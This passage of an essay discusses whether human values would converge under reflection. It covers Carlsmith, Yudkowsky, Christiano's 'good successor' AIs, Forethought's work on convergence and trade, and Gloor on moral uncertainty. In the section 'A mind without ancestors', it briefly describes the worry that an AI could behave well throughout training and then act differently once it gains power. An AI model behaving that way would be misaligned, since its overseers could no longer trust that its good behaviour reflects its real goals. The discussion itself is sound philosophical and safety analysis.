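Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than fill it with paperclips, and that people should be wary of judging one another by what each would do as its ruler. Humans have lived together without sharing exactly the same goals, partly by relying on shared norms and partly by making sure that nobody holds all the power.

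How much shared ancestry narrows the range of values people would reach through reflection is an empirical question, and Carlsmith observes that nobody has shown it narrows the range enough. Tooby and Cosmides's case for a universal human design doesn't settle the question, because differences of degree between two people could still lead them to different values.

Agreement among living humans is also weaker evidence than it looks that their values would converge on reflection. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that people with very different outlooks all want health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. People who agree about curing malaria may disagree about what a healthy person should do with a million years of life. Humanity has also done very little reflecting so far, so agreement now is no reason to expect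 agreement after much more reflection, just as two people who are still close after walking ten metres from the same spot may be far apart after a hundred miles.

Lukas Gloor, who wrote a nine-part series about anti-realism, thinks people differ both in what matters to them and in how they reflect. Some have built their identity around a cause and hold it fixed while they think about everything else. Others want to leave nearly everything open. He attributes this partly to their intellectual histories and partly to temperament, such as how strongly they want a question settled. So even two siblings could start with a different S and a different R.

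Some of Carlsmith's readers thought that humans did not need a shared endpoint. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, an online discussion of the 2024 essay, one of them proposed that a person's values can refer to other people's. If Ann wants Bob to have what Bob wants, then giving Ann complete control gives Bob more of what he wants, however odd his tastes are. Another reader imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food for themselves and doesn't care whether anyone else starves. These people have different goals, but they could all support building an AI that feeds everyone.

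This is probably the best reason to think that shared ancestry helps. Humans don't need identical goals if natural selection gave them enough concern for one another's. But that concern has to survive reflection and extend to enough people. A worker bee may care what her sisters want but not what drones want, and many humans have felt much the same about foreigners. The plan to feed everyone also works only while there is enough food, since the selfish people would turn on each other in a famine.

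The same discussion quotes a test Yudkowsky had suggested for whether two humans share a moral outlook. By this test, even a psychopath shares it if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others, though Yudkowsky allowed that some psychopaths might refuse. A worker bee would presumably refuse a pill that made her love drones, just as a human parent would refuse one that made him stop loving his son. One reader guessed that Yudkowsky was wrong about humans being similar enough to converge. No one has ever seen a human finish reflecting, so nobody in the discussion had evidence that could settle the question.

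### Handing the future to someone else

If even humans might not converge on the same values, a future controlled by other creatures could still be worth having. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked which AIs people could be glad to leave the universe to, even if those AIs were not trying to do what humans wanted. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an AI that tried to do what humans wanted and a 10% chance of extinction.

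He warned against confusing whether such an AI's own welfare matters with whether it would do good things. An intelligent worker bee could suffer and deserve kindness, but would still be a poor choice to rule a galaxy that included drones. He also distrusted the comparison of AIs to humanity's children. People might equally compare them to the companies humans create, and a machine version of PepsiCo that spread through space maximizing profit might have no value.

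But Christiano didn't think that only human values would do. He found the golden rule very compelling, and he would no more want Earth to cheat the people of Alpha Centauri than want one country to cheat another. To see where this leads, he imagined a strange and admittedly impractical way of making an AI:

1. People simulate a planet on a computer and let life evolve there until it produces a civilization.
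2. When this civilization is almost as advanced as ours, they show it the real world and give it control.
3. If every civilization did the same, each would give up its own world and receive another, and none would have to risk extinction by building an AI it didn't understand.
4. Selfish civilizations could cheat by accepting a new world and keeping the old one. So people should first watch how the simulated creatures behave, and give control only to those who would take the same risk for somebody else.

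A civilization of bees might pass this test, and so might the Babyeaters, who reason much as humans do about when to cooperate with a stranger. Passing shows that creatures deal fairly with other civilizations, but it is little evidence of how they treat their own young. People who gave the Babyeaters a galaxy would be treating the adults as they themselves would wish to be treated, but the adults would then eat nearly all of their own children. Christiano applies his golden rule even to those who can't return a favour, such as animals in factory farms. If it also covers the Babyeaters' children, it gives people a reason to refuse the trade.

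He was very unsure about all this. He tentatively guessed that unaligned successors might recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned AI, but said further thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. He treated handing over control as a backup plan.

Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic. He thought that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherited human morality in detail. His Pebblesorters evolved, built civilizations and reasoned well, but would still fill the universe with heaps containing a prime number of pebbles. Christiano doubted that a civilization's value depends on tiny details of its past, such as whether its planet was 10% smaller than ours. So they differ partly about how many kinds of life can be valuable. Many possible histories lie between a slightly smaller Earth and a planet of Pebblesorters, and neither could say at what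 point in that range the value would be lost.

### A mind without ancestors

Companies now build AI language models by adjusting billions of numbers in a computer program, first so that it predicts human writing better, and later so that it gives answers that people or other programs rate highly. Whatever starting attitudes a model has come from this training, not from natural selection for surviving and raising young.

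An AI that learns from an enormous record of people praising, blaming and arguing could end up closer to humans than any bee would be. But it could learn what humans value without valuing it, just as the Pebblesorters' AI could learn which heaps they call correct and have no reason to build them.

Yudkowsky, as Carlsmith quotes him, worries that training rewards an AI for behaving well in a limited range of cases, where many different goals would produce the same behaviour. Like the bee who never expels a drone because flowers bloom all year, an AI might behave well throughout training for reasons that would lead it to behave differently once it had great power or began to reflect on its own goals.

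That argument shows that good behaviour during training doesn't prove that an AI has human values, but it doesn't show that the AI's values are alien. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) objects that people tend to picture an unaligned AI as a paperclip maximizer or an agent with random preferences. It suggests that this picture, more than evidence, may explain why many people think a future shaped by unaligned AIs would be nearly worthless.

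Contingency also matters in practice for AI, because an AI's starting attitudes depend on decisions that people can still change, at least until they give it control. A company can train a second model on different data, compare it with the first, and choose which to keep, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution to find out what else people would have valued.

### From agreement to bargaining

MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, ask how likely humanity is to reach a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could have. They assume that few futures are this good, so a future could be far better than the present and still achieve almost none of the possible value. They consider two ways humanity could reach a mostly-great future.

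One is what they call WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational). This means that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly moved to pursue it. They would have to want the good whatever it turned out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would still want to after learning that something else was better, does not meet this condition.

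The other is partial AM-convergence followed by trade. Here only a minority, though at least one person in a million, reaches the right view and wants to devote most of their resources to it. This minority then bargains with everyone else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think WAM-convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, people may well come to agree about what is good, but the truth could be so strange that they don't care to act on it. For example, a man might suspect that endless reflection would leave him unable to justify buying his partner a birthday present, and still buy it. If anti-realism is true, people are more likely to care about what is good by their own standards, but there is less reason for those standards to match. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on exactly what happiness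 is, which experiences have the most of it, and what kind of brain produces it most efficiently.

This argument relies heavily on the assumption that the target is narrow. If many different futures could be mostly great by human standards, humans would only have to agree roughly, and shared ancestry might well be enough for that. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the assumption in a separate essay. Someone who rejects it can accept nearly everything they say about the details of happiness and still be fairly hopeful about human agreement.

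Trade requires less of people, because they don't have to agree about what is good. Suppose most people want something like a pleasant version of ordinary life, and a few want to create as much happiness as possible. Forethought suggests that the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other reachable galaxies. Each side might then get nearly everything it wanted.

A small invented example shows where the gain comes from. Humans and bees have each finished reflecting and have reached different endpoints. They share 20 planets, and each side starts with half of each kind:

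| Kind of planet | Number | Value of each to humans | Value of each to bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Meadow | 10 | 1 | 9 |

If each side has five planets of each kind, the humans have 5 × 9 + 5 × 1 = 50 points, and so do the bees. If they swap so that the humans get all the forests and the bees all the meadows, each side has 90 points without having changed its mind about anything. Owning all 20 planets would give either side only 100.

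Now suppose that each side also hates what the other does with its planets. The humans can't bear the killing of drones, and the bees think it obscene that human workers breed. If each side subtracts the other's points from its own, both score 50 − 50 = 0 before the swap and 90 − 90 = 0 after it, so the swap gains them nothing. No other division can help both, because any net gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

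| How much each side minds the other's success | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 each | 90 each |
| Half a point for every point | 25 each | 45 each |
| A full point for every point | 0 each | 0 each |

Some conflicts that look like the last row are less complete. Suppose the bees don't mind what humans do, and the humans object only to the killing. Without a deal, the humans have 0 points and the bees have 50. The bees could agree to raise fewer drones in the first place, which would lower their score by two points per meadow. With that promise and the swap, the humans have 90 and the bees have 70. The bees would then reach Sidgwick's milder solution to the population question through a bargain, without any of them having to care about drones.

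Two groups of humans might do worse than the humans and the bees. If both groups valued forests at 9 and meadows at 1, and each wanted its planets to itself, their total would be 100 points however they divided the planets. Forethought gives a similar example with three people. Annie and Bob both care about worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob seem to have more in common, but each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia. So similar starting attitudes may help people agree, but may also leave them with less to trade if they fall just short of agreement.

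Trade also works less well when people's wants have no limit. Someone who wants a comfortable life loses little by giving up the rest of the galaxy, but someone who values every extra planet as much as the last will always want more. If everyone is like that, the best hope is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good, which satisfies two views at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. But the more exactly each side specifies what it wants, the less likely one thing is to satisfy both.

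The worst problem is threats. Once the bees know that humans hate the killing of drones, they could threaten to raise thousands of extra drones and kill them unless the humans hand over some forests. Whether or not the humans give in, they are worse off than if the bees did not exist. Forethought thinks that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future, at least on views that give great weight to bad things. It recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires sacrifices.

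A bargain also leaves out anyone who has nothing to offer. The drones can't trade with the workers, and Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's fear that humans will be in the same position with AIs far more powerful than themselves. The weak would then depend on some stronger party who cared about them and was willing to give something up to protect them. A minority who cared about digital minds could bargain for better treatment of them if the majority had to give up little to provide it. But some of those with power have to care, and Forethought warns that if only a few people hold power, the right view might not be represented among them.

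MacAskill estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5% to 10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. He and Moorhouse think compromise is more likely than agreement to lead to a mostly-great future, but they don't think such a future is likely.

People already disagree about what sort of future to seek. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AIs might contain nothing people now care about, even if the AIs reflected carefully and did nothing humans found offensive. The opposite view, which the thread associates with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", is that a great future must be radically different from humanity. Both sides want to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the thread raises the possibility that they could trade over what comes afterwards.

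### Acting without knowing whether realism is true

Many people are unsure whether there is a moral truth for reflection to converge on. In *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension* (2022), Gloor argues that people can't comfortably be unsure what is right and also be confident moral realists. Someone who can't tell which of several moral theories is true hasn't seen what would make one of them true, so it is odd for her to be certain that it exists.

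He returns to this in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, which replaces a single state of moral uncertainty with several conditions a person might be in. She might trust a process of reflection but not know where it would lead her. Her values might be unfinished, so there is nothing yet for her to be right or wrong about. Or she might be unsure whether realism is true and decide to act as if it were.

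Forethought recommends something close to acting as if there were a truth. It describes three possibilities:

1. Hardly any reflectors with different preferences converge, whether they are humans, aliens or AIs.
2. Humans converge with one another, but aliens and AIs generally don't converge with them.
3. A fair share of humans, aliens and AIs all converge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the least plausible possibility is that only humans converge, though this view is common and fits Yudkowsky's belief in a shared human psychology. Shared ancestry might lead humans to similar values, but they don't think it could lead them all to the same very narrow set of values. That would require something about the world that guides reflection, such as overwhelmingly good arguments or a goodness that anyone could detect in a good experience, and it would probably lead bees to the same values as well.

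MacAskill and Moorhouse then compare what one person could achieve if nobody converged and if nearly everybody did. If nobody converges, her best plan may be to gain power for her own values. Suppose she has a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be a hundred-millionth as good, by her standards, as if she had all of it. Increasing her power a hundredfold would raise this to a millionth. If convergence is broad, the future is already worth much more. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add a millionth of the possible value, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think she could do better than that by devoting her life to it. So they would act mostly on the assumption that convergence is broad.

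The calculation assumes that she cares equally about the two prizes, but MacAskill says he doesn't. He expects that without convergence his reflective preferences would be more ordinary and less concerned with the cosmos, which gives him a further reason to bet on convergence. The calculation also leaves out how likely each possibility is. Someone who thought broad convergence a thousand times less likely than no convergence would need a far bigger advantage to justify betting on it.

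Gloor had objected to a simpler version of the bet in reply to Carlsmith's 2021 essay. In that version, a person who trusts reflection gains a great deal if reflectors converge and loses nothing if they don't, because without convergence no outcome is better than any other. Gloor answered that a person who already has firm values loses what she cared about if she gives them up for the arbitrary result of some procedure. A worker bee would make a serious mistake by her own standards if she handed her colony's future to a panel of reflective strangers in the hope of finding a truth that didn't exist.

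Christiano prefers an AI that does what humans want, even to an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor, mainly because it keeps options open, so people could go on thinking before they did anything irreversible. Some of the benefits don't depend on people reaching a shared endpoint. They could learn facts that matter to the values they already have, as a man who devotes himself to making his puppy happy would want to know if it was really an unfeeling robot. People with unfinished values also need time to work out what they want, and people with finished ones may need time to find a trade like the one over forests and meadows.

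Delay also has risks, since values can drift and someone may seize power while others reflect. Gloor thinks reflection is worth more to a person the more likely she thinks it is to change her mind, so she needn't keep every question equally open. If she is certain that nobody should torture people for fun but has no idea how many people the future should contain, she could ask an AI to hold the first point fixed and help her think about the second. A worker bee following the same advice would probably hold the survival of colonies fixed and leave open what to do about the drones.
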